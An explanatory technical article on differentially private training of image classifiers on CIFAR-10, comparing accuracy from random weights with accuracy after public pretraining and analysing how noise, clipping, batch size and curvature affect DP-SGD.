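# Why differentially private training on CIFAR-10 usually relies on public pretraining, and what training from scratch costs

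## Differentially private training and the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any single record in the data. In neural network training, the records are the training examples and the result is the trained model. For instance, a hospital that publishes a classifier trained on its patients' scans may want a guarantee that nobody can identify a patient from the classifier. The standard method for providing such a guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the influence of each example and adds random noise at every training step. The noise lowers accuracy. Researchers often measure this loss on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs. On this benchmark, a network that starts private training from random weights ends up far less accurate than one pretrained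 on public images.

### Attacks on trained models

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If everyone in a medical study has the same disease, knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) trained an attack model to detect how a classifier's predictions differ between its training inputs and other inputs. The attack worked against classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of the test datasets contained hospital discharge records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger attack, LiRA, in which the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without, and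 checks which group the target model resembles. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA on networks trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, and assumed that at most a tenth of the candidates were members. LiRA's positive guesses became much less reliable, and the examples it flagged changed from one run to the next. Ordinary models probably leak less than the early tests suggested. But a failed attack is evidence only about that attack, while differential privacy limits every attack, including ones not yet invented.

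Reconstruction goes further and recovers the training example itself. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave an attacker the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier and every training image except one. They trained a second network to produce the missing image from such weights, and it produced close copies from a classifier with only 55,000 parameters. They concede that this attacker is unrealistic, but they chose it because differential privacy assumes the same attacker, and because a defence that holds against it also holds against attackers who know less. An attacker who can reconstruct the missing image can also tell which of two candidates it was, so a defence that stops this attacker from inferring membership also stops accurate reconstruction.

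### The definition

Call two training sets neighbours if one contains a single image-label pair that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. In the form given by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a randomized training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

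An outcome here is a complete set of trained weights. The definition still holds if D and D′ are swapped, so the limit applies both to adding an image and to removing one. The training algorithm has to be random because, if it were deterministic, an attacker who knew all the other images could retrain with each candidate for the missing one and see which run matched the published model.

If we ignore δ, adding one image to the training set at ε = 1 can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance can rise to 2.7%. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and an outcome with a chance of one in 10,000 can rise to nearly 30%. These factors also limit membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an image was in the training set, seeing the model can make them at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and at most 99.97% sure at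 ε = 8.

δ is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. In the worst case it is the chance that a given record comes out in the open, so that a dataset of n records would lose δn of them on average. For this reason Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, recommend a δ well below 1/n. Work on CIFAR-10 conventionally sets δ to 10⁻⁵, and 1/n is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the convention only just clears the bar. This matters less than it might, because the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail in that all-or-nothing way. Where the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does.

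Researchers disagree about how small ε has to be. Jebreel and Sánchez treat ε ≤ 1 as the meaningful range. Ponomareva and colleagues call that range strong and anything up to 10 reasonable, though they admit that ε = 10 lets a probability change by a factor of 22,026. They defend the looser limit partly because the definition assumes an attacker who knows everything else and only needs to learn whether one record was used. Reconstructing an image requires thousands of pixel values, and Balle and colleagues found that their best reconstruction attack failed even at values of ε much too large to stop membership inference. They also proved that, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, preventing reconstruction only requires ε to grow more slowly than the number of values in a record. Training at ε = 8 therefore gives real protection against someone recovering a picture from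 the model, but only a weak formal guarantee against a well-informed attacker who wants to know whether the picture was in the training data.

Two properties make the definition practical for training. Anything computed from a private model without going back to the data keeps the same guarantee. Several private computations on the same data are also private in combination, though with a larger ε, so training can consist of thousands of small private steps.

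### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Private versions existed for simpler models before Abadi and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks. One step of their algorithm works as follows.

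1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability B/N, independently of the rest, so the batch holds B examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C: replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. σ is the noise multiplier.
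6. Divide by B.
7. Update the weights: multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it.

Suppose a model has just two weights and the clipping limit C is 1. If one example's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so clipping divides it by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. A second example's gradient, (0.6, −0.3), is already shorter than 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (1.2, 0.5). Removing the first example would move the sum by a distance of 1, the most that any example can move it. Without clipping, removing that example would move the sum by 5, and removing some other image might move it by 500. Because clipping limits each example's effect to C, noise proportional to C can hide whether any particular example was included.

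Batch size also matters. With σ = 4, the noise in this example has a standard deviation of 4 on each number, which is much larger than the sum of (1.2, 0.5). With a batch of 4,096, the division in step 6 reduces that standard deviation to about 0.001 per weight.

The person training the model has to choose C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting it to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) use C = 1 throughout in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. Step 2 takes the most time because ordinary software computes one gradient for the whole batch rather than one per example. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) report in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* that one pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as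 without it.

Clipping limits an example's influence only if the example affects no gradient but its own. Batch normalization, a standard component of image networks, violates this condition. It rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch, so each image affects the gradients of all the others in its batch. Removing one image could then change thousands of clipped gradients, and noise scaled to C would no longer be enough to mask the change. Developers can keep batch normalization by adding noise to the batch statistics or by computing them from public images. De and colleagues replace it with group normalization, which splits the channels of a single image into groups and rescales within each group, so no information passes between images.

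### The privacy accountant

Each training step uses some of the privacy budget. A privacy accountant calculates the total, ε, from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q = B/N, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. The clipping norm is not an input because the noise scales with it.

Abadi and colleagues' accountant uses the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability on D and on D′. At each step it bounds the moments of this loss (averages that give extra weight to large losses). It then adds the logarithms of those moments over all steps and converts the total into ε. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general-purpose theorem available before gave 9.34. With 400 passes the accountant gives 2.55, so four times the training roughly doubles ε. As a rule of thumb, ε grows with q√T/σ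 as long as the noise is large enough.

In practice, developers fix ε and δ first and then look for a combination of noise, batch size and number of steps that satisfies them. More steps require more noise in each step.

Published values of ε should be compared with caution. An accountant gives an upper bound, so a better accountant can give a smaller ε for the same model. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state which accountant they used. The standard calculation also assumes the random sampling of step 1, whereas many programs shuffle the data and split it into fixed-size batches. Ponomareva and colleagues trace this mismatch to the 2016 experiments and consider it an open question whether shuffling protects privacy equally well. The reported ε also doesn't always cover every use of the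 data. De and colleagues, for example, exclude the privacy loss from the trial runs they used to tune their settings.

### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in color. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and belongs to one of ten classes, such as ships, cats and dogs. Random guessing is right 10% of the time. A 40-layer network of the type that De and colleagues use exceeds 95% accuracy when trained without differential privacy.

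The images in CIFAR-10, such as thumbnails of ships, are not sensitive. Abadi and colleagues chose the dataset because it was public and had long been used as a benchmark, and that record is still the main argument for using it. So many people have trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 that any private result can be compared with theirs immediately, which, according to Mokhtari and colleagues, lets the field track how far private training lags behind. Training on CIFAR-10 also takes little compute. De and colleagues could repeat their CIFAR-10 runs five times, but on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, they managed only a limited search with a single random seed.

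Researchers keep using CIFAR-10 partly out of habit. Bao and Bindschaedler list 17 methods whose inventors claimed record results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and 15 of the entries are for CIFAR-10. Mokhtari and colleagues doubt that success on everyday objects carries over to medical images, which look quite different. They recommend keeping CIFAR-10 as a test of private training without any outside data, and using chest X-rays and retinal photographs to test methods where privacy is critical.

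### Three starting points

An accuracy figure on CIFAR-10 means little until one knows what the network had before it saw its first private image.

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so DP-SGD has to use noisy gradients to produce everything from edge detectors to the final classifier.

A privately trained model may have had handcrafted features, which are image descriptors fixed by design. The usual example is the ScatterNet, a network whose filters are predefined wavelets (short, localized wave patterns). Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh introduced it to private image classification. DP-SGD then trains only a linear classifier or a small convolutional network on the ScatterNet's output.

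A model may instead start from publicly pretrained weights. A developer first trains the network without clipping or noise on images that need no protection, then continues training on the private images with DP-SGD. De and colleagues, for example, pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune on CIFAR-10.

Public pretraining has been used with DP-SGD since the method was first applied to deep networks. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues pretrained their CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different images and 100 classes, which they treated as public. They then froze the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and used DP-SGD only on the layers above, reaching 73% accuracy at ε = 8. They did this partly because their software could not efficiently compute a separate gradient for each training example in convolutional layers.

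None of the three starting points uses any privacy budget, because none depends on the private images. With public pretraining, though, the guarantee covers only the private images, so the finished model may still reveal images from the public set.

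## The measured accuracy gap between pretrained and scratch-trained private models

De and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at four privacy budgets, both from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the median test accuracy of five runs at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its last column is the error rate from scratch divided by the error rate after pretraining.

| ε | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
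|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% | 37.9 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% | 29.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% | 15.3 | 5.6 |

At ε = 1, the scratch-trained network misclassifies 4,320 of the 10,000 test images, and the pretrained one misclassifies 530. Raising ε to 8 narrows the gap, because scratch-trained accuracy rises by 24.6 points and pretrained accuracy by 2. But the scratch-trained network at ε = 8 is still 13.3 points less accurate than the pretrained network at ε = 1, so pretraining improves accuracy more than loosening the privacy guarantee does. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the standard deviation between runs is at most 0.6 points.

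Pretraining matters much less without privacy. De and colleagues' 40-layer network exceeds 95% accuracy when trained from scratch without privacy, so pretraining could add at most 5 points. Under differential privacy, pretraining adds 15 points at ε = 8 and 38 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, privacy lowers accuracy by more than 37 points when training from scratch, but by at most 5.3 points with pretraining, since the pretrained private network still reaches 94.7%. At ε = 2, the pretrained private network is about as accurate as a non-private network trained from scratch.

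The two accuracy columns come from different networks, which slightly exaggerates the gap. The scratch figure at ε = 1 comes from a 16-layer network and the other three from a 40-layer one, while the pretrained figures come from a 28-layer network with much wider layers. De and colleagues also pretrained the 40-layer network, which reached 95.6% at ε = 8, compared with 81.4% from scratch. The gap at ε = 8 is therefore 14.2 points for the same architecture, rather than 15.3. The wider network was more accurate after pretraining at every privacy budget they tried, so the table probably overstates the gap a little at the smaller budgets too.

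Most of the pretrained network's accuracy comes from the public images. When De and colleagues froze the pretrained layers and trained only the final classifier layer with DP-SGD, the network reached 93.1% accuracy at ε = 1.

### The record for training from scratch

Histories of private training on CIFAR-10 sometimes begin with the 73% accuracy that Abadi and colleagues reached at ε = 8 in 2016, but that model was not trained from scratch, because its convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-100. For almost six years, published results from random weights at similar privacy budgets stayed below 73%. Bao and Bindschaedler list 66.2% at ε = 7.53 for Papernot and colleagues, who changed the network's activation function. Dörmann and colleagues then reached 70.1% at ε = 7.42 with large batches. In early 2022, Klause, Ziller and colleagues raised the from-scratch record to 71.7% at ε = 7.5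 with a nine-layer network (*Differentially private training of residual networks with scale normalisation*).

De and colleagues published their 81.4% result in April 2022, a gain of 9.7 points. A little of that gain came from the looser privacy budget. Their 40-layer network improves by 2.6 points between ε = 6 and ε = 8, so half a unit of ε adds roughly 0.6 points. The rest of the gain came from a better training recipe, which included averaging the gradients of several altered copies of each image. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the recipe was still less accurate than training on handcrafted ScatterNet features.

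Klause and colleagues soon added their own extra normalization layer to the new recipe and reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8. As of December 2026, this appears to be the highest accuracy at that ε for a network that starts from random weights, uses no outside data and keeps the full DP-SGD guarantee.

It is hard to be certain that 82.5% is the record, because nobody maintains a complete list. The public leaderboard for private image classification omits that result and still lists 81.4% as the best without public data. Papers on new methods also tend to report gains over a baseline that may be well below the record. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), for example, reports beating DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer network at every privacy budget tested except ε = 2. De and colleagues reported 79.5% for that kind of network at ε = 8, so a method could beat that result and still fall short of 82.5%.

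Since 2022, accuracy has improved more clearly at small privacy budgets. *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2023) used a network with about 256,000 weights, one thirty-fifth as many as the 40-layer network. Its filters detect a pattern in several rotations and reflections without learning each one separately. Its accuracy was higher than De and colleagues' at every budget, by 6.2 percentage points at ε = 2 but only 0.2 at ε = 8.

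*DiSK* (2024) reports 59.7% at ε = 0.5, which is higher than De and colleagues' result at ε = 1. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64.4% at ε = 1 for a method that uses part of its privacy budget to find the most useful weights and then updates only those. But at ε = 8 it reaches 72.8%, almost ten points below the record, and the paper's DP-SGD baseline is weak, at 68.5%. The paper's comparison with earlier work leaves out both De and colleagues and Hölzl and colleagues.

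Bao and Bindschaedler list a higher accuracy at ε = 1, 72.3%, for Tang and colleagues, whose network first trains on synthetic images generated by a random process. This pretraining uses no real photographs, but the private training doesn't start from random weights, so the result doesn't count as training from scratch.

The next table takes the best of these scratch results at each budget and compares it with the pretrained network of De and colleagues.

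| ε | Best scratch accuracy | Source | Gap to the pretrained network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4% | *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* | 30.3 |
| 2 | 72.1% | Hölzl and colleagues | 23.3 |
| 4 | 78.3% | Hölzl and colleagues | 17.8 |
| 8 | 82.5% | Klause and colleagues | 14.2 |

Four years of work have closed about a fifth of the gap at ε = 1 and 2, and about one point of it at ε = 8. This comparison understates the gap, because the pretrained figures date from 2022 and were not the best even then. De and colleagues note that Bu and colleagues had already reached 96.7% at ε = 1 with a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. Measured against that result, the gap is 32.3 points.

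The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, a harder task with only 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, De and colleagues' pretrained network reaches 70.3%, while *DiSK* reports 22.7% from scratch, a gap of 47.6 points. At ε = 8, the pretrained network reaches 81.8%, while Hölzl and colleagues report 48.4% from scratch, a gap of 33.4 points. The gaps are this large even though both scratch results are more recent than De and colleagues' own.

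### How far the figures can be compared

Different groups get different results from the same recipe. Hölzl and colleagues ran the original code of De and colleagues for the 40-layer network and got 52.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 80.4% at ε = 8, below the original 56.4% and 81.4%. Klause and colleagues ran the recipe on a 16-layer network and got 81.25% at ε = 8, above the 79.5% that De and colleagues report for that network.

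Software may be part of the explanation. *DP-Mix* (2023) points out that the results De and colleagues obtained with the JAX library differ from a reproduction in PyTorch.

These differences are as large as the margins between recent records. Klause and colleagues lead De and colleagues by 1.1 points at ε = 8, while two groups using the same recipe on the same type of network can differ by 1.75 points. It is therefore less certain who holds the record at ε = 8 than the ranking implies. Klause and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence for the extra normalization layer, since their 16-layer network scored 82.5% with the layer and 81.25% without it. These differences are too small to account for the gap to pretraining, which at ε = 8 is about eight times the largest of them.

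Bao and Bindschaedler found a similar problem when they tested 11 private training methods. They reproduced the reported results of all 11 in the original settings, but only 7 fully delivered the claimed improvements with other datasets or networks. Among the methods that fell short, they found results from a single run, narrow sets of test tasks and missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). The noise in DP-SGD makes a single run especially unreliable, because a lucky draw can be mistaken for a new record.

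The papers also use different privacy accountants to calculate ε. De and colleagues and Klause and colleagues used Rényi accounting, a descendant of the 2016 method. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used De and colleagues' recipe as a baseline, but with a newer numerical accountant. This accountant generally gives a tighter bound, so the baseline may have needed slightly less noise for the same ε. (The paper's own method uses 500 public images to estimate the curvature of the loss, so its results do not count toward the scratch record.) The accountant does not affect the gap in the first table, because De and colleagues used the same one for both starting points.

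All these values of ε also leave out the privacy lost in tuning. In their scratch experiments, De and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to choose a learning rate and noise multiplier for each privacy budget, then retrained on all 50,000. Klause and colleagues reset the budget for every run of their search and acknowledge that this does not preserve differential privacy. Tuning a model this way on private data, such as a hospital's patient scans, would give a weaker guarantee than the published ε implies. The values for the pretrained models have the same omission, so it casts more doubt on the absolute accuracy at a given ε than on the difference between the columns.

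### A 2026 result that protects only the images

In July 2026, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reported 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.61% at ε = 8 for an 18-layer network trained from random weights. Taken at face value, the ε = 1 result would be more than 18 points above the best other scratch result at that ε, but still 11.7 points below the pretrained network of De and colleagues.

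Rao and colleagues obtain this result with a privacy guarantee that they acknowledge is strictly weaker than DP-SGD's. Their method protects the images but not the labels, which it treats as public. They have in mind cases such as chest X-rays whose diagnoses already appear in a public registry.

The paper's formal definition doesn't quite fit this setting. Under it, as in DP-SGD, two datasets are neighbours if one has an extra image-label pair. But if the full list of labels is public, anyone can count the examples and see whether one has been added or removed. The method could at most hide which image goes with a given label.

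Their training step works as follows.

1. Sample a batch, with 250 images on average.
2. Run each image through the network to get ten probabilities, one per class.
3. Replace those ten numbers with a random set of ten probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution that leans slightly towards the network's output.
4. Compute the loss from the random probability of the correct class.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss and update the weights, with no clipping and no further noise.

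Step 3 adds so much randomness that, under the paper's settings, the network's own output makes up less than a tenth of the average random vector. The model remains accurate because, as Rao and colleagues prove, the noise on average shrinks the gradient each image would produce in ordinary training without changing its direction.

The proof of privacy has a more serious problem. It shows that the random probabilities from step 3 are differentially private, and then argues that step 5 uses only those probabilities and never the images. If that were so, the gradient would inherit the guarantee. But step 5 also uses the images. In a network with a single layer, the gradient for the weight that connects pixel k to class j is

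∂L/∂Wⱼₖ = (∂L/∂zⱼ) · xₖ

where L is the loss, zⱼ is the network's score for class j and xₖ is the value of pixel k. The Dirichlet noise randomizes the first factor. The second factor is the raw pixel. For each class, the update is therefore a copy of the image multiplied by a random number, and with a batch of one it would show the picture. In a deeper network, the gradient of the first layer contains raw pixel values in the same way. Averaging over 250 images blurs them together, which may make an attack difficult, but the proof does not rely on that blurring or measure it.

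As the algorithm is written, the proof seems to cover only the random probabilities, not the trained weights that a developer would publish. Batch normalization is a second problem because it lets each image change the probabilities of every other image in its batch, while the proof only bounds how far an image can change its own ten probabilities. A valid guarantee for the weights would probably require clipping the gradients and adding noise to them, as DP-SGD does, which would reduce accuracy.

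## How clipping and noise weaken each training step

The damage noise does to a DP-SGD training step depends partly on how large the noise is relative to the gradient, and this ratio is easy to estimate.

### Signal and noise in one update

The average of the clipped gradients in a batch cannot be longer than C. It is usually much shorter, because the gradients of different images point in different directions and partly cancel. The noise on each weight has standard deviation σC/B after the division by the batch size B. For a network with p weights, the whole noise vector has a length of about

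σC√p / B

De and colleagues trained a 16-layer network, WRN-16-4, from scratch. In this notation, from *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), 16 is the number of convolutional layers, and 4 means that the layers are four times as wide as in the original design. The network has about 2.7 million weights, so √p is about 1,640. The noise is 6.4σ times as long as C at a batch size of 256, and 0.40σ times as long at 4,096. De and colleagues used the larger batch, with σ = 3 for ε = 8 and σ = 10 for ε = 1. Their noise was therefore 1.2 times as long as the longest possible signal at ε = 8, and 4 times as long at ε = 1.

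The noise is four times as long as the signal, but it is spread over 2.7 million directions, and the gradient points in only one of them. Along that direction, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.0024C. Unless the average gradient is very short, each update still moves the weights the right way by roughly the right amount. It also moves them a longer distance in a random direction perpendicular to the gradient, and the harm this does depends on the shape of the loss surface.

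### The trade between noise and steps

Noise matters less over many steps because random errors partly cancel. If the gradient kept pointing the same way for T steps, its total effect would grow in proportion to T, while the total noise would grow only in proportion to √T. With unlimited steps, training could average out any amount of noise.

The privacy budget limits the number of steps. As a rule of thumb, ε grows with (B/N)√T/σ for batch size B, N training examples and T steps, so halving σ at the same ε and batch size cuts the number of steps to about a quarter. De and colleagues' 16-layer network trained for 2,468 steps with σ = 3 at ε = 8. With σ = 1.5, it could train for only about 617 steps under this rule.

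Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, turn the rule into a formula. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for one example over the whole of training, here written r:

r = B√T / (√2 · Nσ)

ε ≈ r² + 2r√(ln(1/δ))

For the 2,468-step run, r is 0.96 and the formula gives ε ≈ 7.4, close to the accountant's 8. Fixing ε and δ thus fixes r. For a given batch size and dataset, the developer can then take more steps only by adding more noise to each one.

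De and colleagues looked for the best trade-off between noise and the number of training steps at ε = 8 and a batch size of 4,096, retuning the learning rate for each noise level. Validation accuracy peaked at σ ≈ 3 and about 2,500 steps. Training accuracy peaked there too, so overfitting does not explain why the longer, noisier runs did worse. In non-private training, more steps almost always raise training accuracy.

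More training data can improve both privacy and accuracy at the same noise level. Sander and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4 once on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and once on all 50,000 training images, with the same noise, batch size and number of steps. Doubling the data cut ε from 13.7 to 7.1, because each image entered half as many batches on average. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.0%.

### Why larger batches help

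De and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with batch size, even though the rule of thumb seems to imply that large batches have no advantage. Under this rule, if B doubles while ε and T stay fixed, σ must also double, so the noise per weight, σC/B, does not change.

Sander and colleagues explain this by showing that the rule holds only when σ is above about 2. Below that, ε climbs steeply, which they call a "privacy wall". They quote an approximation that replaces 1/σ with √(exp(1/σ²) − 1). The replacement is 3% larger than 1/σ at σ = 3, 31% larger at σ = 1, and 3.7 times as large at σ = 0.5. ε climbs steeply at low σ because random sampling protects an image only if an attacker cannot tell which steps used it. When the noise is small compared with C, an attacker who sees every update can pick out those steps.

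A batch of 4,096 with σ = 3 and a batch of 256 with σ = 0.19 have the same noise per weight. When Sander and colleagues shrank the batch and σ together in this way on CIFAR-10, training for 2,500 steps, accuracy hardly changed. But the small batch offers almost no privacy, because its σ is far below 2. Reaching ε = 8 with a batch of 256 requires a much larger σ, and so more noise per weight. Large batches help because they let σ stay above 2 without raising the noise per weight.

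Beyond that point, larger batches reduce the noise only slightly. De and colleagues' 40-layer network used a batch of 16,384, four times as large as their 16-layer network's, with σ = 9.4 at ε = 8. It had 22% less noise per weight, but it also ran for 19% fewer steps. After adjusting for the shorter run, the larger batch reduced the noise by only about 13%.

*Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) supports the same conclusion mathematically. It gives a condition under which a higher sampling rate always reduces the effective noise variance and finds that the reduction is larger outside the limiting case that theorists usually study. Kalinin later proved a related conjecture that the paper had left open.

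Doubling B at a fixed number of steps doubles the computation. Sander and colleagues reduce the computation needed for tuning by searching for good settings with small batches at the same σ/B, then running the large batch once. On ImageNet, this cut a search run from four days on 32 GPUs to less than a day on one. It helped them reach 39.2% accuracy from scratch at ε = 8, compared with De and colleagues' 32.4%. Part of the gain came from doubling the batch to 32,768 and cutting the steps from 72,000 to 18,000, with σ fixed at 2.5. This left ε almost unchanged, halved the noise per weight and raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

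### What clipping costs

Clipping can change the direction of an update as well as its length. Suppose a model has one weight, and three examples have gradients of −1, −1 and +5. Their average is +1. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the gradients become −1, −1 and +1, which average −1/3, so the update moves the weight the wrong way. This error is a bias, so taking more steps does not average it out. Raising C to 5 removes the clipping and the bias but makes the noise five times as large, so choosing C means trading bias against variance.

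The bias also means that training no longer follows an ordinary loss surface, because the average clipped gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as De and colleagues note.

A small C tends to work well. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, every clipped gradient has length C. Lowering C further shrinks the signal and the noise equally, and a higher learning rate makes up for the smaller update. De and colleagues therefore divide the update by C, and find that the best learning rate is then the same for every C up to 1. Other groups had also found that a wide range of small values works almost equally well. De and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing the noise may matter more than reducing the bias. Sander and colleagues tried values of C other than 1 and saw no improvement.

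### Is the number of weights to blame?

The length of the noise vector grows with √p, where p is the number of weights, so several research groups concluded that large networks are unsuited to private training. De and colleagues call this idea a "curse of dimensionality". Their own settings can be used to test it, and the table adds the length of the noise, calculated from 2.7 million weights for WRN-16-4, about 9 million for WRN-40-4 and 36.5 million for WRN-28-10. The last count comes from *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018).

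| Network | Start | ε | σ | Batch size | Steps | Noise length ÷ C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-4 | Random | 1 | 10 | 4,096 | 875 | 4.0 | 56.8% |
| WRN-40-4 | Random | 1 | 40 | 16,384 | 906 | 7.3 | 56.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | Pretrained | 1 | 21.1 | 16,384 | 250 | 7.8 | 94.7% |
| WRN-16-4 | Random | 8 | 3 | 4,096 | 2,468 | 1.2 | 79.5% |
| WRN-40-4 | Random | 8 | 9.4 | 16,384 | 2,000 | 1.7 | 81.4% |
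| WRN-28-10 | Pretrained | 8 | 9.4 | 16,384 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 96.7% |

At ε = 8, the pretrained network and the 40-layer network trained from scratch had the same batch size, noise multiplier and number of steps. The pretrained network has four times as many weights, so its noise vector was twice as long, yet it made less than a fifth as many errors. At both privacy budgets, the most accurate network had the longest noise vector. The number of weights alone therefore cannot explain why training from scratch does badly. Tramèr and Boneh came to a similar view after matching parameter counts.

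Network size still affects accuracy when training starts from random weights. De and colleagues trained networks of 16 to 100 layers with the same σ and batch size, and tracked their accuracy as ε rose to 64. Without data augmentation, the 16-layer network was the most accurate at small ε, but some deeper networks overtook it as ε grew. The deeper networks learned more slowly, probably because of the noise. When each image's gradient was averaged over 16 altered copies of the image, the 40-layer network was already well ahead at ε = 8. A larger network can therefore be better if the privacy budget allows enough useful steps. The compact network of Hölzl and colleagues fits this pattern, since its lead was large at ε = 2 and almost gone at ε = 8.

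Theory also doesn't rule out training large models privately. In the worst case, the error of private optimization grows with the number of weights, as it does when privately estimating the average of a set of vectors. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) proves that this growth can disappear for convex problems (those whose loss surface is a single bowl) if the gradients are large in only a few directions. It also reports that the gradients of language models during fine-tuning lie mostly in a few directions. The theorem does not cover neural networks, which are not convex. The fine-tuning measurements make it plausible that a pretrained model tolerates noise in millions of dimensions, but they don't show whether a network with random weights would.

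### Why curvature matters

A short calculation shows what the noise costs in a single step. Let w be the weights, η the learning rate, G the gradient of the loss L, m the average clipped gradient and z the noise. The update replaces w with w − η(m + z). For a small step, the new loss is approximately

L(w) − ηGᵀ(m + z) + (η²/2)(m + z)ᵀH(m + z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move.

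Now average over the noise. Since z averages to zero, every term that contains z only once disappears. What remains of the noise is zᵀHz, the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs of weights. The noise on different weights is independent, so pairs with i ≠ j average to zero. Each pair with i = j contributes Hᵢᵢ(σC/B)². The sum of the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ is the trace of the Hessian, tr(H), so the expected change in the loss is

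−ηGᵀm + (η²/2)mᵀHm + (η²/2)(σC/B)² tr(H)

The last term is the increase in loss caused by the noise. The number of weights affects it only through the trace, which adds up the curvature along every weight. A network of 1,000 weights, each with curvature 10, has a trace of 10,000. A network of a million weights, of which 500 have curvature 10 and the rest have none, has a trace of 5,000. With the same σ, C, B and η, the second network's noise vector is about 32 times as long, but the noise raises its loss by half as much, because noise along weights with no curvature does not raise the loss.

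The learning rate also matters, because the loss added by noise grows with η² and the progress only with η. In the two ε = 8 runs with the same noise settings, De and colleagues used a learning rate of 4 from scratch and 1 after pretraining. If the curvature were equal, noise would add a sixteenth as much loss per step for the pretrained network. Smaller steps are probably enough for that network because its weights start closer to a good solution. A scratch-trained network could also use a lower learning rate, but it would then make less progress in each of its limited number of steps.

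The calculation applies to one small step. Over 2,000 steps, the noise can move the weights to regions where the loss surface has a different shape, so the trace at the start is not enough to predict how the whole run will go.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, use the same expansion to compare private training from scratch with private fine-tuning. They set the clipping norm to 1 and assume that clipping shrinks the average gradient by a factor c without turning it. With the best possible learning rate, the expected improvement per training example is then

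½|G|⁴ / (B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²tr(H)/(Bc²))

where Σ describes how much the gradients differ between examples. The last term in the denominator is zero in ordinary training. Bu and colleagues call it the "decelerator". A larger batch shrinks it but increases the first term, so if the total number of examples processed is fixed, there is a best batch size.

The paper illustrates the formula with invented values, setting tr(H)/c² to 200 million for training from scratch and 2 million for fine-tuning, with everything else equal. The formula then implies that private training from scratch improves the model about one-eighth as much per example as non-private training with small batches, while private fine-tuning improves it nearly three-fifths as much.

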